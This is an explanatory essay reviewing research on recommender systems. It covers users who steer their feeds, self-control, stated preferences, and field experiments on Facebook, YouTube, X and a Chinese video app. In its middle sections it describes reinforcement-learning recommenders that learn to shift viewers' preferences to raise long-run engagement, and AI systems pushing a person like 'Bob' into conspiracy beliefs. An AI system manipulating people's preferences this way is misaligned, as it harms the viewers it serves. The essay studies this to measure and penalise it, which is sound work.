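Likes can also affect which of their sincere opinions people express, and even this test would miss that. The same woman might care about the ban, rents and school meals, but post only about the ban because few people like her posts about the other two. She would believe every word she wrote, and a survey would find all three opinions unchanged. She may simply have decided to write about what people will read. But if she has come to think of her posts about school meals as failures because few people liked them, she is judging what was worth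 saying by the number of likes, as in application capture. Researchers could look for this by showing people their old posts without the like counts and asking which ones they are glad they wrote, soon after they join a platform and again a few years later. If their choices increasingly matched the likes, even among posts that independent readers thought equally good, the likes would probably have become part of how they judged their own writing.

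## How viewers steer the feed or give in to it without changing their aims

The behaviour a platform records can misrepresent what a viewer wants, even when her aims haven't changed. She may skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want a week of similar ones, or she may watch ten videos she had meant to leave alone.

### Skipping a song one enjoys

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish naive users from strategic ones. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way she enjoys most at the time. A strategic user chooses a way of responding that gives her the most enjoyment over all *T* items she expects to see:

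$$\text{naive: } \max_{B_t}\, U(Z_t,B_t) \qquad\qquad \text{strategic: } \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\right]$$

*Z* is the recommended item, *B* is the viewer's response, *U* is her enjoyment and π is her rule for responding. The expected total depends on her belief about how the recommender learns from her, which may be wrong. *U* is the same in both formulas, so a viewer can go from naive to strategic without enjoying different things.

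Suppose a music app plays a listener a cheesy pop song. She would get 5 points of enjoyment from hearing it and none from skipping it. But she thinks that if she listens, the app will play similar songs for the rest of the session, and she will tire of them and get only 2 points from each. If she skips, she expects a mix of songs that give her 3 points each. With ten songs to come, listening gives her 5 + 20 = 25 points and skipping gives her 30, so she skips. With three songs to come, listening gives her 11 points and skipping gives her 9, so she listens. If she believes the app learns only from likes, she can hear the song without pressing "like" and still expect the mix, which gives her 5 + 30 = 35 points with ten songs to come.

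Her tastes are the same in all three cases, but the app records a skip in the first and a full play in the other two.

Steering can also make groups of viewers look more different than they are. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, model a platform that shows new viewers a mixture of videos, observes what they watch and then settles on one kind to recommend. A majority and a minority each have their own favourite kind, and both groups enjoy mainstream videos. A minority viewer who watches mainstream videos risks looking like one of the majority. In the paper's worked example, minority viewers therefore skip every mainstream video, although they would enjoy most of them, and watch every video of the minority's kind, including the ones they don't like.

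In the platform's records, the two groups would appear to have nothing in common. If minority viewers learned to exaggerate over several months, their tastes would appear to narrow even though they had not changed. These viewers would also be worse off, because the platform would overestimate how much they like the minority's videos. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each exaggerating viewer would do at least as well if the others in her group stopped. One remedy they propose is that the platform promise to ignore mainstream viewing, as if it automatically switched on a private mode.

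Viewers may have other reasons to steer. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to stop their own opinions from shifting. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a majority who rate up items that only a minority likes, so that the system learns to recommend them to the minority. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups, and so engaged for the sake of other people's feeds as well as their own.

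### The music-player experiment

Steering is hard to detect on a real platform because changing the algorithm also changes what people see. Cen and colleagues built a music player that chose songs at random, and varied only what they told listeners about it. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

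The researchers randomly varied two things:

- **Incentive.** They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that it was learning what the general population likes.
- **Information.** Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. A third group received no such information.

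People who thought likes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among people who thought listening time mattered most. That is about 1.8 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The group that received no information averaged roughly halfway between the two.

The incentive also affected how people used the player. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and used the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent about 18% less time on each song, perhaps because they were sampling quickly to train the player on their tastes.

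Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think this wasn't the main cause:

1. People who expected recommendations used the other controls more, although the instructions never mentioned them.
2. People told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, although their instructions didn't mention those either.
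3. Younger and older participants responded to the incentive differently. Those under 35 mostly skipped more, while older ones mostly used likes, dislikes and the other controls more. A hint from the researchers should have affected both age groups in the same way.

The second reason is weak, because an obliging participant who hears that the player is tracking listening time might well stop using likes. There was also no clear sign that the information had less effect on people who expected no recommendations and so had nothing to gain from steering. They may have brought habits from Spotify, as the researchers suggest, or been trying to help with the research.

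The effect of the incentive is better evidence because each participant saw only one description of the study, and neither description revealed which behaviour counted. It was also larger among people who often used services like Spotify, who presumably cared more about getting good recommendations. Still, the promise of recommendations may have made some people more interested in the task, and an interested listener might press more buttons without any plan.

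### How many viewers steer

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their own algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described steering, 28% did not and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied widely. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to say yes. But some answers were specific. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk.

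Other surveys give similar figures. Haupt and colleagues found that about 60 of 100 American TikTok users did something to influence their future feeds. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares people's answers with those of AI models built to imitate them, reports that 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to influence what they would see. All these samples came from websites that pay people for online tasks, and these workers may think about algorithms more than most people do.

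Much of this steering is also honest. Someone who presses "like" on a song she loves, in order to hear more like it, is giving the platform accurate information. Her record becomes misleading only when she presses "like" on things she doesn't enjoy or avoids things she does enjoy, and the surveys don't measure how often that happens. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly behave non-strategically. That could be true even if half of all viewers steer now and then, because most clicks might still be non-strategic.

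### Two selves and one feed

A strategic viewer gives up enjoyment now for a better feed later, while a viewer with weak self-control does roughly the reverse. One of the TikTok users Haupt and colleagues surveyed thought the app kept showing certain videos because "I almost always get sucked into watching them".

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model such a viewer as two selves who share one feed. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, while the reflective self looks ahead. A session works as follows:

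1. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.
2. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self until it has had enough. After each item, it wants another with probability *q*.
3. Each item also takes time, which the reflective self could have spent on something worth *W*.
4. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*. If it does, the viewer carries on automatically. The reflective self can leave only when the impulsive self isn't interested.

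The session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, and the second lasts until the impulsive self lets go. If the viewer opens the app at all, the expected number of items and the expected net benefit to the reflective self are

$$\text{items}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness", after the quality that makes people reach for another crisp. The table shows the results for *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

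| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise the session from five items to six, but one leaves the viewer better off and the other leaves her worse off. A platform that sees only the length of her session can't tell the difference. Her values, *v* and *W*, never change, but if the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, her sessions lengthen until she suddenly stops opening the app, because she can foresee that a visit would leave her worse off than staying away.

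The platform in this model tries to benefit viewers, and it goes wrong only by treating longer sessions as a sign that they are benefiting. Real platforms also earn money from longer sessions, so they have less reason to notice the mistake. If the videos that are hardest to stop watching are also better, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is disputable. A nurse who watches silly videos after a night shift may get more from them than she admits when she plans her week. But we can ask whether her aims have changed without deciding which self is right. If, on reflection, she wants what she wanted a year ago but gives in to the feed more often, her problem with self-control has grown while her aims have stayed the same.

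### Limits people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for self-control problems in a field experiment. In 2020, they studied how roughly 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). They gave some people temporary incentives to use social media less, and let some set limits on their own future screen time.

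Participants continued to use social media less after the incentives ended, which the researchers take as a sign that it is habit-forming. Economists use "habit formation" for any process in which using something today makes people use more of it later. This includes both scrolling automatically on sitting down on a bus and developing a taste that grows with use. We therefore can't tell from the lasting effect whether past use changed what people wanted. Some participants may also have learned, after using Instagram less for a while, that they didn't miss it.

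The limits are better evidence that aims had stayed the same. People who could limit their own use of social media used it substantially less. Someone who restricts tomorrow's scrolling evidently wants to scroll less than she expects to. The experiment also suggests that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid too little attention to how habits build up, so some people who needed a limit probably didn't set one.

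Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. The figure depends on the model, and people may, on reflection, want the remaining 69%. According to another version of their brief, the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. A platform can be addictive in this sense even if its users' aims never change.

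### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a feed ranked by engagement contains posts people say they want, as it should if engagement reflected their considered wishes. They studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

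People rated the tweets chosen for engagement slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets chosen for engagement 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets, so engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted. These tweets also expressed much more anger than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

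Milli and colleagues then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, out of roughly twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely fixed this, so asking people what they want doesn't have to produce this bias. The researchers also note that Twitter had already chosen half of their small pool for engagement, which may have left few civil tweets from the other side.

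Like the earlier comparison of X users' feeds with their stated values, the study covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's wishes had changed.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a larger gap when it asked young adults to curate their own news feeds. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants tended to move the most engaging posts down. Unlike the Twitter users, they didn't cut out the other political side, and they said they wanted to see politically diverse views. Both studies gave people a small set of posts to choose from, and neither could show whether people would enjoy living with their choices.

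### Feeds that follow requests

Live trials come closer to answering that. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that shows viewers feedback buttons, written by a language model to suit what they are looking at, and re-ranks their feeds based on their responses. Its developers tested it for several months on a random share of adult users in the United States and Canada. The full system reduced signs of bad experiences with the feed. With the buttons but no re-ranking, people clicked 3.3% more, but the feed did not improve.

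The comparison suggests that people's requests contained useful information that the ordinary ranking had missed. Engagement can also rise without any benefit to the viewer, as it did when the buttons alone produced extra clicks.

*Dear Algo* (2026) evaluates a feature that lets people say in their own words what they want to see. Each request lasts up to seven days. In July 2026, the feature's developers randomly switched between two ways of finding posts for the same request, and had a language model judge the results for 1,278 users. These judgements can show whether posts matched the requests, but a viewer may still find a matching post dull.

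*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), the largest recent trial of alternative rankings, re-ranked Facebook, Reddit and X for six months in a study of 9,386 people, but a panel of experts rather than viewers chose the rankings, based on their likely social benefits. A trial of similar length in which viewers set the ranking themselves could show whether they stuck with their requests or drifted back to what engaged them.

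### Reading a change in the record

Suppose a viewer's feed offers her ten political arguments a week. In spring she watches two of them to the end, and in autumn she watches eight. The platform would have the same record under any of three explanations. She may have come to want political arguments. She may have enjoyed them all along but skipped most of them to stop them from taking over her feed, until the app added a "show less" button and she no longer had to. Or the recommender may have found arguments she can't stop watching, although she would still rather see news about her friends.

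Two further observations would distinguish the three explanations. If she had been steering in spring, she would have watched about eight of the ten quarrels as soon as the platform offered her a session it promised not to learn from. In autumn, the platform could let her choose the next day's feed in advance. She would ask for many quarrels if she had come to want them, but few if she had only been steering or giving in.

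However, viewers may want a private session for reasons other than steering their feeds. About 30% of the TikTok users surveyed by Haupt and colleagues said they would watch a wider range of videos in a private mode, and roughly a third of those wanted it for content they currently avoided, such as embarrassing videos. Hiding an interest out of embarrassment still makes a viewer's ordinary viewing history misrepresent her, as steering does.

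Engagement data can also miss a real change. A viewer who has come to want quarrels may skip them because she knows how quickly they would fill her feed, so her record wouldn't show the change. Collecting data from millions of people doesn't remove the problem, because a new design can push all of them in the same direction at once. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that gets more likes. People may prefer its recommendations, or they may enjoy them less and press the like button more often to get something else.

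### Whether stated preferences are any better

Stated preferences are unreliable too. People may describe the feed they think they ought to want. In another study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 300 people said that an article's source mattered to them when they shared news, but they showed no preference for trustworthy sources when they judged hypothetical articles. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* points out that people may also misreport their preferences to a platform to influence what it recommends. Milli and colleagues' participants had little reason to do this, since their answers went to researchers.

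*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what people wanted. Participants approved the resulting descriptions, but the interviews often failed to establish which preferences mattered more. A request for more positive posts could therefore produce a better feed than a 170-word description that dwelt on someone's minor interest in fashion workshops. The researchers have since added a step in which people rank their priorities.

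These faults matter less for detecting a change than for working out what someone wants. Suppose a viewer always overstates her interest in documentaries by two points out of ten. If her real interest falls from 6 to 4, her answers fall from 8 to 6, which still shows the correct two-point drop. The comparison fails if her bias also changes, for example because news coverage of addictive apps makes her more ashamed of what she watches.

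Choices that people make in advance about their later viewing avoid some of the faults of both measures. Setting a screen-time limit takes some effort, so it is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, and the person does it when she is not tempted by a video. She may still set the limit too low out of guilt and remove it an hour later. But if she sets it again every week, she probably still wants to watch less, however much she ends up watching.

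## Whether recommendation changes what viewers want

A recommender can lead a viewer to exceed her own screen-time limit by showing her videos she can't resist. It could also change her tastes until she no longer wants a limit. A system trained to increase engagement over months could learn to do this by trial and error, without anyone at the platform intending it.

### How changing a viewer could pay

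Some tastes produce more engagement than others. The platform may have more videos that suit them, or the people who hold them may feel strongly and click more. A recommender that plans only for the next click treats a viewer's tastes as fixed. But Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that platforms increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase its total reward over many steps. Such a system can increase that total by showing videos that get little engagement today if they make the viewer easier to engage next month.

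Suppose showing a viewer news of her friends produces 5 points of engagement a day, and showing her political quarrels produces 2. After ten days of quarrels she develops a taste for them, and they produce 8 a day. Over the first ten days, news of friends produces 50 points and quarrels produce 20. Over thirty days, the totals are 150 for news of friends and 180 for quarrels (10 × 2 + 20 × 8). A recommender trained to maximise ten-day engagement would show her news of her friends, while one trained to maximise thirty-day engagement would show her quarrels.

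Short-sighted recommenders can also shift tastes, for instance by giving people more and more of whatever they clicked on first. The shift is only a by-product, since the later engagement doesn't count towards their training. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of either kind occurs in practice.

### Predicting a shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before anyone uses it. The method has five steps:

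1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders offered people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences at each moment from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training rewards the model for inferring preferences that predict the person's next choice. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Here, people choose an item more often the more they value it.
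3. Simulate the new recommender. It offers some items, the model predicts a choice, that choice joins the history, and the model infers the person's next preferences.
4. Run the same simulation with a recommender that picks items at random. The resulting "natural" shifts stand in for how people would have changed with no recommender.
5. Train the new recommender to increase engagement, with a penalty for moving people away from their natural path and from their starting preferences.

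The penalty depends on how much more people value what they watch than they would have valued it with other preferences:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here *x* describes the item a person chooses at step *t*, and *u* lists her preferences under the new recommender. Combining *x* and *u*, as in Hron and colleagues' exposure game, gives the item's value to her. The "safe" preferences are either her natural ones or those she started with.

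A quarrel is now worth 8 to the viewer who has developed a taste for them. It was worth 2 when she started, and we can suppose it would be worth 3 if she had used the random recommender. If the training subtracts a third of each gap, 6 and 5, the quarrel scores 8 − 2 − 1.67 = 4.33. It then ranks below news of her friends, which is worth 5 by all three standards. Subtracting a third of each gap gives the same result as averaging the three values, which Carroll and colleagues weighted equally.

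### What happened to the simulated viewers

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated viewers, whose true preferences they knew. They trained their model on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. They designed the simulated viewers so that their preferences tended to shift towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. They also made viewers with certain tastes more predictable, and so easier to engage.

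The table gives the total value of what viewers chose under each recommender, judged by three sets of preferences. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By starting preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
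| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by pushing viewers with similar starting tastes towards the same narrow set of tastes, far from where they began. What they ended up watching had no value when judged by their starting preferences. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by about 30%, a significant loss for a company that depends on advertising.

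These recommenders trained directly on the simulated viewers. A platform would have to rely on the model's predictions about its users, so the researchers also trained recommenders using only the model. The penalty still raised the true total, to 15.52 from 3.36 without it. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate of the unpenalised total was 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so it badly underestimated the harm done by the recommender without the penalty.

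The simulation shows that a recommender can find and exploit a way to change people when one exists. It can't show that one exists on YouTube, because the researchers wrote the rule by which their simulated viewers change and chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. The simulation also defines a viewer's "preferences" as whatever best explains her current choices. In the model, a real viewer who skipped songs to steer her feed, or kept watching against her own wishes, could therefore be indistinguishable from someone with different tastes.

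The natural baseline is debatable as well. A month of random videos would also change people, and not necessarily in the same way as a month without any app. The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome. If a recommender introduced someone to jazz and she came to love it, her new taste would count against the recommender just as a new taste for quarrels would.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

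To decide which changes to penalise, a designer has to decide whose preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by extending a standard model of decisions, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Their extension, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets the reward function change too:

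$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

*S* is the set of possible situations and *A* the set of actions. Θ is the set of a person's possible "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs and moods. *T* gives the probability of moving to each new situation and cognitive state, and *R* is the score that a person in state θ would give to a step. A person in one state can also score steps that happen while he is in another, so he can score the same feed differently before and after his state changes.

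In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One session of conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, and one ordinary session turns him back.

| Who is judging | Ordinary session | Conspiracy session |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob has three sessions, either all ordinary or all conspiracy theories. By his original standards, the three ordinary sessions are worth 30 in total and the three conspiracy sessions −300. By his later standards, the ordinary ones are worth −300 and the conspiracy ones 300. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them would show him conspiracy theories. He would score the first conspiracy session −100 and, after his standards change, the next two 100 each, for a total of 100, compared with 30 for the ordinary sessions.

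Stronger objections from the original Bob would only delay this. If he scored the first session −300, conspiracy theories would still have the higher total from the fifth session onwards, starting at 100 points against 50. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if the average score after a lasting change in a person is higher than the best average without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change.

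They compare eight rules for choosing whose scores count. The middle column shows what each rule recommends if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

| Whose scores count | What Bob gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is in each session | Conspiracy theories, given three or more sessions | Can make it pay to change people |
| Bob as he ends up | Conspiracy theories, even for one session | Ignores every earlier objection |
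| Bob as he started | Ordinary feed | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | Ordinary feed | Gives up on improving him beyond that |
| Bob as he is in each session, but the system may not change him | Ordinary feed | Rules out helpful influence |
| Bob now, ignoring all later sessions | Ordinary feed | Can favour clickbait |
| One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone has to decide which Bob is right |
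| Every version of Bob, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Ordinary feed | Often allows only inaction |

Most of the rules seem to handle Bob well, but he is an easy case. Carroll and colleagues adapt a harder one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to write poetry but would hate a poet's life once he had it. A system that follows his starting preferences would push him into that life and keep him there. The rule based on what he would have been without the system would do the same, since he would have kept his ambition, and so would the rule that ignores later sessions.

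The rule that forbids any change in Bob and the rule that protects every version of him both leave Derek alone. But they fail Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, because they prevent an AI trainer from nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more.

Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Any rule that looks only at the scores must therefore treat them alike, either nudging Diana and radicalising Bob or leaving both alone. Many people would want to help Diana and protect Bob. Only the rule under which a designer picks the right version of each person can do both, and the designer can't derive that choice from the mathematics. Bob's later approval can't settle it either, because the change he approves of also changed his standards.

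A recommender that sometimes fails to get Diana off the sofa does much less damage than one that radicalises Bob, so a platform might reasonably accept the caution. But a feed has to show something, so "doing nothing" is hard to define. In an example about clickbait, the paper treats showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary.

Cognitive states also combine desires and beliefs, and the difference matters here. Bob might want conspiracy theories for their own sake, or he might want the truth as much as ever and believe that they contain it. In the second case, good evidence could end his interest in them.

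### Experiments that switched feeds off or slanted them

Experiments with real people have mostly measured political opinions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users engaged less and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

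On YouTube, the worry was that recommendations lead people towards ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. An earlier version, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, explains the design used in three experiments with 7,851 people:

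1. Participants answered questions about their views.
2. A week later, they visited a site that looked like YouTube and started with a real video about gun control or the minimum wage.
3. They watched or skipped it, then chose the next video from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. For some people, most recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen. Others got an equal mix of both sides.
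4. They answered questions about their views again.

The slanted recommendations substantially changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes.

However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The people in Chandio and Nithyanand's study who became more extreme had a year to do so. Liu and colleagues also caution that they did not test long exposure or study especially susceptible groups, and that academic experiments can't feasibly detect very small effects.

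Another reason the result provides little evidence about the incentive to change viewers is that the slanted recommender followed a fixed rule about which side to show. It did not learn what kept each person watching over time, so it could not learn to change people in ways that would keep them watching.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might miss its effects. If the algorithm had already lastingly changed people, they would look the same with or without it. In 2023, X users could choose between chronological and algorithmic feeds, so the researchers could also switch the algorithm on for people who weren't using it.

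The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. About 85% said they stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

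| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

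Switching the algorithmic feed on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. Among the outcomes, 25.2% of people moved to the algorithmic feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents.

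The content of the algorithmic feed probably explains these results. Conservative posts were about 20% more common there than in the chronological feed, posts by political activists were about 27% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. The results therefore depend on what X's algorithm favoured in the summer of 2023, and another platform's algorithm might push people in a different direction or not at all.

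Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effects of switching it on. If it had, political views in the group that had it switched off would have moved by about −0.12, but they moved by +0.02. That group was three times as large as the group that had it switched on, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the missing effect.

But the two halves of the experiment involved different people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for such differences left the results much the same, but people who change a default may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't measure. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, which would have directly tested whether the effect wears off.

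### Whom people follow

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because the algorithm shows a user posts by accounts she doesn't follow, and she follows some of them. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she still sees posts from those accounts. This explanation doesn't require any lasting psychological change.

The researchers checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed. The researchers also used data from the few hundred participants who ran a browser extension to see what their chronological feeds would contain. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 60% higher for those who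 had been moved to the algorithmic feed than for those who had not.

So the follow list can keep part of the algorithm's selection in the feed after the algorithm is switched off. This would also explain why Facebook users who left the site altogether in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, since they stopped seeing the accounts they followed as well.

It is less clear how much of the lasting difference in opinion comes from the follow list. The researchers randomised feeds, not follows, so people whose views had already shifted may have sought out accounts that agreed with them. The change in follows also looks small beside the change in opinions. The share of people with a conservative account on their list rose by 3.7 percentage points, while the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4, although the first figure would miss any conservative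 accounts added by people who already followed one. An opinion formed by reading a persuasive argument can also last for months without any help from a feed.

Policy priorities are the outcome on X that comes closest to what people want, because participants ranked the issues they thought most important. Participants moved to the algorithmic feed gave more weight to inflation, immigration and crime. But someone who already cares about safety will rank crime higher if they come to believe it is rising, even though what they want hasn't changed.

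### A reminder to go to bed

Like the follow list, a recommender's own record of a user can preserve a change, but the user can't see that record. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), studies a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 am and 5 am, until one had appeared in the user's feed.

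Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher among users due to get the reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning from the campaign:

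1. Beforehand, the recommender underestimated how much some viewers liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence that it was wrong.
2. The campaign put a celebrity in front of these viewers, and some of them responded.
3. The recommender updated its picture of them and began to offer more videos of related kinds.
4. The new selection suited them better, so they watched more.

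On this account, the viewers' tastes never changed. They would have enjoyed these videos in April, but the platform had no evidence of that until May. This closely fits Stigler and Becker's idea of stable tastes, and it means that people's behaviour can change for eight weeks without any change in what they want.

The feeds changed in roughly the way this explanation predicts. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of treated users' recommended videos rose by 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 2.4% for books. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had already appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds. Luo and colleagues also report that celebrity recommendations rose most among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, about whom the recommender had most to learn, but the differences between groups with different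 prior exposure were not statistically significant.

However, the researchers inferred from the feeds that the recommender was updating, rather than observing it directly. Feeds also change when viewers' tastes change. Someone who came to like games and watched more of them would be offered more games.

Luo and colleagues divided viewing into what the recommender offered and how often people watched what it offered, and found that both changed. People watched a larger fraction of their recommendations in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. The researchers think the recommender had become better at picking videos within each category. A general increase in people's appetite for short videos would produce a similar pattern, although live streams, which the video recommender doesn't choose, showed no increase.

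People who stayed up until two in the morning for a week may also have kept doing so out of habit. Luo and colleagues reject this explanation because habit should repeat old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed across 38 categories. But later nights would themselves change the mix if people watch more games and fewer book reviews at two in the morning than at noon.

The effect is surprisingly large under any of these explanations. Only 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the boost led to a reminder for about 16 more users in every 100. If those users account for the whole difference, one video of under thirty seconds raised their late-night use by about 93%. A result that large needs to be repeated on another platform.

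### Resetting the feed

A platform could test whether such a change is in the viewers themselves by undoing the parts it controls. After the sleep campaign, it could have restored the recommender's April profiles for half the treated users. If their late-night use then fell to the level of the untreated users, the new profile had been sustaining it, whereas if it stayed high, the viewers had changed. On X, researchers could return people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one and, with their consent, unfollow the accounts they had followed in the meantime.

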